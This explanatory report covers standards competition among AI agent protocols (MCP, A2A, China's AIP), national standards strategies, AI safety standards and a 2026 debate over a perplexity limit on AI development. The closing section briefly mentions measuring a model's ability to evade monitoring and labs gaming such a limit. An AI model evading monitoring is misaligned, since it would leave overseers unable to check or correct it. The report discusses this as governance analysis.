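The largest number is more than 100 times the smallest, but they measure different things. Many MCP servers run on a user's own computer or inside a company, where an internet search can't find them, so 640 is a lower bound. Directories can include servers that don't work. *Characterizing Network Centralization and Observability in the Remote MCP Ecosystem* (2026) found listed servers that timed out or returned errors. The number of active servers can also change quickly. In *Exposed by Design*, the number of confirmed servers fell by 41.6 percent within 72 hours. Directories also list different servers. *From Docs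 to Descriptions* (2026) gathered more than 10,000 servers and found only 862 that appeared in all three directories it compared.

The distribution of installs matters more to the theory than the total. AgentMarketIndex's figures imply that ten listings account for 65 percent of all measured installs, and 200 listings for 85 percent. If use is similarly concentrated, a rival protocol could match most of what MCP's complements offer with only the popular servers, rather than all 78,000.

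Some companies do publish records of active use:

- Tool calls from ChatGPT users in August 2026 were 98 times their January level, according to the Agentic AI Foundation's *MCP Usage Surged as the Protocol Went Stateless* (2026).
- The email service Resend passed a million MCP calls in a month.
- Calls to the database company Neon's server have grown by about 14 percent a week since August, as *Neon's Agents Pick MCP Over the CLI* (2026) reports. At that rate they double in a little over five weeks.

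These call figures are better evidence of use than downloads, since each call is an agent doing something. But OpenAI hasn't published its January figure, so 98 times that level could be a large or a modest number of calls. One request to a chatbot can also set off several calls. Companies with flat usage have little reason to announce it, so the published cases probably overstate typical growth.

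There is less public data on A2A's adoption. More than 150 organisations back it, and A2A Protocol reports that it is used in production in supply chains and financial services, but doesn't give the number of delegations. Membership lists are the weakest measure of adoption, because a company can join a foundation without using its protocols.

Multi-homing, where a firm supports more than one protocol, inflates all these measures. If 100 firms each support two rival protocols, each protocol can have 100 recorded adopters, and the counts don't show which one the firms would drop first.

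### MCP and the seven assets

Applied to MCP, Shapiro and Varian's list of seven assets gives a strong position for the protocol and a much weaker one for Anthropic.

| Asset | MCP's position |
|---|---|
| Installed base | Large, but no firm controls it |
| Intellectual property | Given up: MCP is open source |
| Capacity to innovate | Five dated specifications in two years and over 2,500 contributors |
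| Head start | 19 months ahead of China's AIP |
| Manufacturing skill | Barely relevant, since copying software costs almost nothing |
| Complements | Strong: thousands of servers, including official ones for Blender and DaVinci Resolve |
| Brand and reputation | Strong: a neutral host, and support from Anthropic's main competitors |

Anthropic gave up exclusive control of the first two assets. That probably strengthened the last two, because a competitor has less to fear from a protocol that Anthropic can't close. So a standard can win without its sponsor collecting the later profits that sponsors hope for in Katz and Shapiro's analysis. Anthropic may gain in other ways, for example if its models become more useful with more tools.

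The list can't show that these assets caused MCP's lead. MCP has had no rival of similar size at its own layer, and it has mainly competed with older ways of accessing tools, such as custom connectors and command-line programs. The title of the Neon article gives one result of that competition, but only for a single company.

### Breaking changes and switching costs

In 2026 both protocols made changes that broke existing software, which gives a rough view of what it costs to switch.

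Before July, an MCP client opened a connection with a handshake that established the protocol version and what each side could do. The server could then issue a session ID, which the client had to include in every later request. The 28 July specification removed the handshake and sessions. Each request now carries the protocol version and the client's details, so any copy of a server can answer it. This makes busy services easier to run, but developers have to change software that relied on sessions.

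A2A 1.0 changed the protocol's messages. The command "message/send" became "SendMessage", and the task state "working" became "TASK_STATE_WORKING". A program written for the old names can't read the new ones, so A2A's developers added a compatibility mode that converts between version 0.3 and version 1.0. Even so, the JavaScript kit didn't reach a full 1.0 release until 22 July, four months after the specification was final.

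Neither change seems to have driven users away. MCP calls from ChatGPT more than doubled in August, just after the July release, although that figure doesn't measure how many servers had moved to the new version. Rewriting the software seems to take months at most, far less than the years of skill that David thought kept typists on QWERTY.

But an upgrade tests only part of lock-in. Users who upgrade expect everyone else to follow, and the compatibility mode lets them still connect with those who haven't. Someone who left for a rival protocol would have to do similar rewriting and would also lose access to the existing network. The breaks therefore suggest that switching costs are modest, but provide little evidence about the network effect.

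### China's AIP

The clearest rival to MCP and A2A comes from China, which in June 2026 released GB/Z 185-2026, a series of seven documents on connecting agents, together with protocols called AIP. The Ministry of Industry and Information Technology's *AI Enters the “Era of Collaboration”!* (2026) says that more than 70 companies helped write the series, and that MCP and A2A have not produced a consensus and don't fully meet the industry's needs.

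| Part | What it specifies | Nearest counterpart |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Overall architecture | None |
| 2 | Identity codes | None |
| 3 | Registration, accounts, credentials and authentication | Partial: MCP and A2A cover how agents present credentials |
| 4 | Descriptions of what agents can do | A2A's agent cards |
| 5 | Discovery of agents | Partly A2A, and the discovery protocols |
| 6 | Interaction, in pairs or groups | A2A |
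| 7 | Calling external tools | MCP |

Parts 4, 6 and 7 do jobs that MCP and A2A already do, so the theory of standards wars applies to them. Part 2 is new. In A2A, as Kang and Diponegoro observe, an agent exists once it has published a card. Under the Chinese series, a registration provider first verifies the agent, then opens an account, assigns a unique code and issues credentials, which it can later suspend or revoke. Two agents must check each other's identity before they interact. This makes agents traceable and lets whoever runs the register shut an agent out. Cao (2026), in *AI agents get ‘digital ID cards’ under China’s first connectivity standard*, compares the codes to identity cards.

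The "Z" in GB/Z marks the series as voluntary guidance. However, *China will Accelerate Agentic AI Standardization*, from SESEC, a European project that monitors Chinese standards, reports that officials plan to make the part on identity codes mandatory after pilots. All agents operating in China, including foreign ones, might then need a code.

A legal requirement can work without any network effect. In the 100-user market, a user who moves alone from A to B sees her payoff drop from 60 to 20.5. A penalty of 40 for staying on A would leave her with 20, so she moves even if she expects nobody to follow. Every user faces the same penalty, so no one has to predict what the others will do.

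A mandatory identity code would be a milder measure than this, because it wouldn't have to force anyone to stop using MCP or A2A. An agent could carry a Chinese code and still call its tools through MCP. Adoption of Parts 4, 6 and 7 would still be voluntary, though bundling AIP software with registration systems might increase it.

The adoption evidence so far consists of launches. 第一财经's *给“AI”发身份证！国内首个智能体互联标准体系发布* (2026), citing state television, reports that officials had issued more than 2,000 identity codes by late July. According to a company release on 中华网, *研祥集团签署AIP生态合作倡议，助力智能体互联国家标准落地应用* (2026), the industrial computer maker EVOC signed an AIP cooperation initiative with 38 companies and institutions. *China Launches First National Standard Pilot for AI Agent Interoperability*, an item on an aggregator site, describes a pilot backed by 18 organisations, including Meituan, Didi and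 Lenovo. None of these sources gives the number of agents using AIP or of messages sent over it.

Chinese developers have kept building for MCP and A2A. openJiuwen's *agent-protocol*, an open-source toolkit on a Chinese code-hosting site, implements both. Ant Group joined AAIF four months after the national series appeared.

Some Chinese engineers have proposed combining the systems. *Multi-agent Collaboration Protocol Suite* (Li, Liu and colleagues, 2026), a draft submitted to the Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), describes identity codes and gateways for agents that talk to each other over A2A and may reach tools through MCP. Another IETF draft, *Agent Communication Gateway* (2026), describes a gateway that translates between protocols. Anyone can submit a draft, and the IETF warns readers to treat drafts only as work in progress. Both drafts predate the release of GB/Z 185, and neither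 shows that a working converter exists between AIP and MCP or A2A.

### Do coding agents make converters cheap?

Lock-in may matter much less than it did for railways or modems if AI coding agents can write a converter between protocols in an afternoon. This is plausible because MCP and A2A have public specifications and exchange structured text, which coding agents handle well. Such agents would also make it easier to support several protocols at once.

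It remains an inference, because the adoption records don't measure what a converter costs to build or how much of the network's benefit it preserves. The preserved benefit matters more, because in the 100-user market the converter had to preserve about 80 percent of it before a lone user would move, and cheaper code doesn't guarantee that. Converting an MCP tool call into a Part 7 tool call should lose little, since both involve a named tool, some inputs and a result. But a converter can't issue an identity code, so if a Chinese platform turns away unregistered agents, even perfect translation preserves none of the benefit of reaching that platform.

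Someone also has to update the converter each time either protocol changes. Coding agents were already in wide use during the four-month wait for A2A's JavaScript kit, so writing the code may not have been the only bottleneck. Testing and review may have taken longer.

Cheap converters would also give firms less reason to agree on a standard at all. If a connector cost a hundredth of what it does now, the 10,000 connectors that MCP makes unnecessary would cost as much as 100 do today. Lock-in would weaken partly because the network effect had shrunk. A useful experiment would have coding agents port the ten most-installed MCP servers to a rival protocol, then record the cost, the errors and how many ports still worked after the next breaking change.

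## What official records show about national rivalry and safety standards

China's AIP protocols are part of a much larger effort by the Chinese government to write technical standards at home and gain more influence over international ones. The US government also promotes American AI standards, mostly by supporting industry and exports. Both governments publish far more about the standards they have written and the programmes they have launched than about who uses them.

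### China Standards 2035

China Standards 2035 began in 2018 as a research project, although commentators often describe it as a strategy. For example, China Briefing's *China Standards 2035 Strategy*, a guide for foreign companies, says that China officially launched the strategy that year. The Standardization Administration of China ran the project, the Chinese Academy of Engineering did the main research, and more than 300 experts contributed, according to SESEC (2019). They had two years to produce a report advising the government on what its strategy should be. The researchers wanted to keep national standards and association standards (written by industry groups), and to drop China's three other kinds, which were sectoral, local and enterprise standards.

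Ministries and local standards bureaus fiercely resisted the recommendations because they expected to lose power (Sheehan, Blumenthal and Nelson, *Three Takeaways From China's New Standards Strategy*, 2021). The government never fully adopted them. In October 2021 it instead published the National Standardization Development Outline, which Wei (2022) traces to the project's findings. Judging by SESEC's English translation, *Outline for National Standardization Development* (2021), the outline kept the project's call for more work in international bodies and closer cooperation with countries in the Belt and Road Initiative, China's overseas infrastructure programme. It also gave industry a larger role, but kept sectoral, local and enterprise standards. The outline lists AI as a field for standards research, alongside quantum information and biotechnology, but none of its numerical goals concerns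 AI.

One of those goals was for the "conversion rate of international standards" to pass 85 percent by 2025, according to the translation of the *National Standardization Development Outline* published by CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University. SESEC's version shows that this is the rate at which China turns international standards into domestic ones. It therefore doesn't measure how many Chinese standards other countries use. Sheehan and colleagues give the number little weight because officials have a lot of freedom in deciding what counts as international and what counts as aligned.

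### What the two governments count

In November 2026 China's market regulator said the country had led the development of 78 international AI standards. Xinhua's *China leads development of 78 international standards on AI* (2026) divides them into 29 general standards, on subjects such as data governance, and 49 for particular uses, such as smart cities and manufacturing. Xinhua doesn't report how many of the 78 have been published or how many companies outside China follow any of them. It also doesn't report how many standards other countries led, so China's share of the total can't be calculated from the article.

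Some of China's standards work takes place in SC 42, the joint AI committee of two global standards bodies, ISO and IEC. China's national AI committee is also called SC42. In April 2026 a Chinese standards institute brought together more than 30 experts and senior figures from research institutes and companies such as Huawei and Alibaba to discuss international work. According to SESEC's *SAC/SC42 (Artificial Intelligence) April Updates* (2026), the problem they faced was that Chinese AI companies abroad were poorly aligned with international standards and adapted badly to foreign rules. Those companies would have less adapting to do if Chinese standards already prevailed abroad.

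SESEC also describes a Chinese workshop on ten draft standards for AI chips and computing. One draft had drawn overwhelmingly negative feedback because many major chip makers could not meet its requirements. If the committee published it anyway, a count of China's national standards documents would rise by one, even if few chip makers could follow the new standard. The count of 78 international standards would not change.

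The United States relies more on industry to write standards than China does. In February 2026 the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) launched the AI Agent Standards Initiative, whose aims include "cementing U.S. dominance at the technological frontier". NIST's *Announcing the "AI Agent Standards Initiative" for Interoperable and Secure Innovation* sets out three lines of work: supporting industry-led standards and American leadership in international bodies, supporting open-source protocols, and researching agent security and identity. The National Science Foundation contributes to the second by funding the development and security of open-source projects, according to NIST's *AI Agent Standards Initiative* (2026). The first steps were a request for information, a concept paper and listening sessions, which don't show that anyone has adopted a standard.

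A separate export programme bears more directly on adoption. Groups of American companies offer foreign buyers a complete AI package, from hardware and data to models, security and applications. In the U.S. Department of Commerce's *Department of Commerce Begins Inaugural Call for Proposals for American AI Exports* (2026), an under secretary says the programme will help build the world's AI infrastructure on "American technology, standards, and values". The department received 78 applications, according to its *Commerce Statement on Application Conclusion, Next Steps of the American AI Exports* (2026). Stan (2026) reports in *Salesforce is among 33 groups the US picked to export ‘Super Intelligence’* that the department named the first 33 consortia in November, and that they can get diplomatic support, faster export reviews and priority referrals for federal financing.

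Being named to the programme does not guarantee a sale, and a sale does not necessarily spread a standard. Also in November, the department announced a deal to allow exports of tens of billions of dollars of American chips to Qatar (*Commerce Department Announces SI Partnership Deal with Qatar*, 2026). Those chips could run agents that use MCP, AIP or both. But a buyer that builds its systems around one supplier's cloud will find it expensive to switch, which can keep customers with American suppliers even if no American standard wins.

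### Does leading in standards bring lasting advantage?

The argument that a country can gain from shaping standards starts with patents. A company that gets its patented technology into a standard can collect royalties from everyone who follows it, and has a head start in making products that comply. As customers buy equipment that fits the standard, switching to another becomes more expensive. A government can help by paying engineers to write proposals, since whoever writes the early drafts often strongly influences the final text. It can also require its own standards in the railways and networks it finances abroad. Some scholars add that technical choices can carry political values. In Arthur's terms, the government is trying to give its side the early lead that later becomes irreversible.

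*What Washington Gets Wrong About China and Technical Standards* (Sheehan and Feldgoise, 2023) accepts parts of this argument but contends that Washington overestimates China's success. A bad standard has to get past a committee that works by consensus, and companies then have to choose to use it, since most international standards are voluntary. Many companies already ignore standards from the International Telecommunication Union, where Chinese participants reportedly submit dozens of weak proposals, often to collect a subsidy for each one.

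Sheehan and Feldgoise offer several kinds of evidence:

- China took part in 668 ISO committees and subcommittees in 2021, up from 465 in 2005, which put it third behind the United Kingdom and Germany.
- It held 69 ISO secretariats, the posts that run committees. That was slightly fewer than in 2016 and ranked sixth.
- Of 15 American organisations that answered a NIST request for information, one described undue Chinese influence and two more said that the concern existed.
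- Apart from a handful of railways, they found few documented cases of Chinese companies using standards to lock in Belt and Road countries.

The first two figures can't settle the argument because, like Xinhua's 78, they measure activity. A country with few secretariats could still write the one standard that everybody uses. The 15 responses bear more directly on manipulation, but the sample is small, and Sheehan and Feldgoise acknowledge that some organisations may have kept quiet for fear of a backlash in China. All of this evidence predates the agent protocols.

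Sheehan and Feldgoise's argument that companies can ignore a bad standard is strong before a market tips toward one standard and much weaker afterwards. In the 100-user market, a lone user who ignores the standard that the other 99 have chosen is much worse off. Sheehan and Feldgoise make a similar exception for 5G, because a phone has to work with everyone else's network. A government can also make a voluntary standard compulsory at home. They describe how China could push a domestic standard through the International Telecommunication Union and then require foreign companies to follow it in China as an "international" standard. This requirement would protect Chinese firms at home even if nobody abroad adopted the standard.

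The case for lasting advantage is weaker for agent protocols than for 5G. MCP and A2A are open source, so their originators collect no royalties from them. MCP also became widely used without going through ISO or any other official international body, so counts of committee posts would have missed it. Better evidence of national influence would be foreign tenders that require a country's standards, or foreign products built to them. No such figures accompany China's 78 standards or the 33 American consortia.

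### Where safety standards could have network effects

Network effects are less obvious for AI safety standards than for protocols, and the main safety standards do rather different jobs.

| Standard | What it covers | Force | How a firm shows it complies |
|---|---|---|---|
| ISO/IEC 42001 | How an organisation manages its AI | Voluntary | Outside auditors can certify it |
| NIST's AI Risk Management Framework | Steps to govern, map, measure and manage risk | Voluntary | No official certificate |
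| EU harmonised standards | Detailed ways to meet the AI Act's duties for high-risk systems | Voluntary, but following them gives a presumption of compliance | Assessment by the firm or an outside body, depending on the system |
| China's GB/T 46347-2025 | How mature an organisation's risk management is | Voluntary | A graded assessment, now in pilots |

The European standards are late. The European Commission originally asked for them by April 2025, and the EU has since postponed the duties they support. A harmonised standard appeals to companies largely because following it makes it easier to show that they comply with the law, however many others follow it. China's standard could gain force in a similar way. SESEC expects the pilots in software, internet services, finance and defence to make the standard a practical condition of market access, as SESEC says has happened with other voluntary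 Chinese standards.

Mutual recognition, in which one country accepts another's certificates, could produce something closer to a network effect. Suppose ten countries each require a separate audit that costs a developer 100, for a total of 1,000. If eight of them accept a certificate for standard A, the developer pays 100 for those eight and 200 for the other two, or 300 in total. If a ninth country accepts it, the total falls to 200. Standard A becomes more attractive as more regulators accept it, even if no developer cares what other developers choose.

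Shared auditors would be an indirect network effect. If more companies seek certificates for one standard, more auditors learn it, and audits should become cheaper and quicker to arrange. The gain probably levels off once there are enough auditors.

A shared safety test could produce the most direct network effect, because each additional model that takes it makes its scores more useful. Buyers can't easily tell which of two AI models is safer if the developers used different tests. ISO/IEC 42001 and GB/T 46347 would not produce this effect because they assess how an organisation works, and two companies with the same certificate may sell models of very different safety.

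Even where a network effect exists, companies can follow several safety standards at once, and some of the work for one carries over to another. The Chinese standard GB/T 46347 draws on ISO/IEC 23894, international guidance on managing AI risk that Europe adopted in 2024. SESEC expects companies that have prepared for the AI Act to find significant overlap. The overlap is probably greater in procedure than in substance, because ISO's general approach defines risk by its effect on an organisation's objectives, while the AI Act covers risks to people's health, safety and fundamental rights. A company could keep one risk register for both, but would still have to assess each risk in two ways.

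### Rules that differ and rules that conflict

Two safety rules can differ without being incompatible. New York's law gives AI developers 72 hours to report a critical safety incident. California's gives them 15 days, or 24 hours if the incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury. A developer can meet both states' deadlines by reporting to both within 24 hours when there is such a risk and within 72 hours otherwise. The laws may also define incidents differently or require different details, which would add paperwork but wouldn't prevent a company from complying with both.

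Rules conflict when obeying one means breaking the other. If one country required a developer to keep all records of an incident for five years and another required it to delete them after one year, no single policy would satisfy both. The developer would have to separate its records by country, if the laws allowed that, or leave one of the markets.

When safety rules differ but don't conflict, countries seldom need to settle on one standard, because a company can usually meet the strictest requirement everywhere. For example, if two standards set different limits on the temperature of a kettle's handle, a kettle that meets the lower limit satisfies both. One product can't meet conflicting rules, just as one train can't run on incompatible railway gauges, so an agreement between regulators is worth much more in those cases. Analysts who count every difference between national AI rules as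 fragmentation will overstate the problem unless they check how many are conflicts.

### A yardstick for limiting AI

In late 2026, the leading American labs began arguing about another kind of safety standard, a common measure for deciding when AI development should pause. On 22 November, Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, proposed using perplexity, which measures how well a model predicts text it hasn't seen.

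A language model divides text into tokens (words or parts of words) and gives each possible next token a probability. Its loss is the average of −log p over the whole text, where p is the probability it gave to the token that actually came next. Perplexity is e raised to the power of the loss, and lower is better. A model that always gave the correct token a probability of one in four would have a loss of about 1.39 and a perplexity of 4. KIberblick's *OpenAI will KI-Tempo an der Perplexity messen* (2026) gives GPT-3.5's loss on OpenAI's internal source code as about 0.99, a perplexity of about 2.7.

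Pachocki suggested that labs commit to common limits, based on perplexity and other measurements, and not cross them until they could understand and monitor AI behaviour well enough to reach a set milestone. Mowshowitz (2026) reports in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* that Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, supported the idea. On 30 November Altman and Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, argued in the company's *People must remain in control of the future* for limits on how capable superintelligence becomes relative to people. According to Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get*, they wanted labs to put safeguards in place before each increase in capability.

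Anthropic's chief science officer, Jared Kaplan, replied on 4 December in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026). He published Anthropic's loss curve and called loss an excellent research tool, but objected to using it alone to set a limit. Loss measures only pretraining, the stage in which a model learns from text, and misses reinforcement learning, the later stage in which a model learns from rewards for doing tasks well. *OpenAI提议给AI设“限速牌”，Anthropic回应* (凤凰网科技, 2026) and *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit* (Lorica, 2026) give Kaplan's figures for four OpenAI models.

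| Model | Pretraining loss | Overall capability score |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | Baseline | 127 |
| o1 | About the same | 142.5 |
| o3 | About the same | 149 |
| GPT-4.5 | Lower | 137 |

A limit on loss would have stopped GPT-4.5 before o3, although o3 was more capable. Mowshowitz similarly observes that pretraining scores in OpenAI's published data changed little between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, almost three years later. A limit slightly beyond GPT-4's score would have allowed most of OpenAI's progress in those years.

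Kaplan's second objection is that a lab could make its loss look worse without weakening the model. Larsen, Lifland and Westover (2026) give an extreme example in *Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal*. A model that never produces the letter Z assigns it zero probability, so its perplexity is infinite on any text containing that letter, but it could still be extremely capable. Kaplan's third objection is that a limit on pretraining would push labs towards more reinforcement learning, which he thinks carries a greater risk of AI behaving in ways its developers didn't intend.

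Scores from different labs are also hard to compare. Suppose two models predict the same passage equally well, with a total loss of 100. If one divides the passage into 100 tokens and the other into 80, their losses per token are 1 and 1.25. Measuring loss per character would remove this particular difference. Larsen and colleagues also think an outside body could fairly easily build a shared test dataset.

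The two sides disagree less than their exchange suggests. Pachocki himself listed progress outside pretraining as a difficulty, and he wanted other measurements alongside perplexity. Kaplan would add a model's capability after all its training, its ability to evade monitoring, and how much it speeds up AI research. Labs could report all of these, so they need not settle on one measure. A common measure still has a network effect, because each lab's figures become more useful when others publish comparable ones.

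A limit is harder to sustain than a measure. Suppose two labs each get a payoff of 3 if both respect the limit and 2 if neither does. If only one respects it, that lab gets 1 and the other gets 4. Each lab then does better by breaking the limit, whatever the other does. In the 100-user market, by contrast, nobody wants to leave a standard that everyone else is using. A penalty of 2 for breaking the limit would make respecting it the better choice for both labs. They might also respect it without a penalty if they feared an uncontrolled race more than they valued getting ahead.

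A penalty works only if someone can detect a breach, and Pachocki did not say who would judge whether one had occurred. Larsen and colleagues support a perplexity limit as one part of a wider scheme, but say auditors would need to read the labs' pretraining algorithms and datasets to catch subtle cheating. They also warn that labs could keep discovering better training methods while the limit was in force and then use them all at once when it ended.
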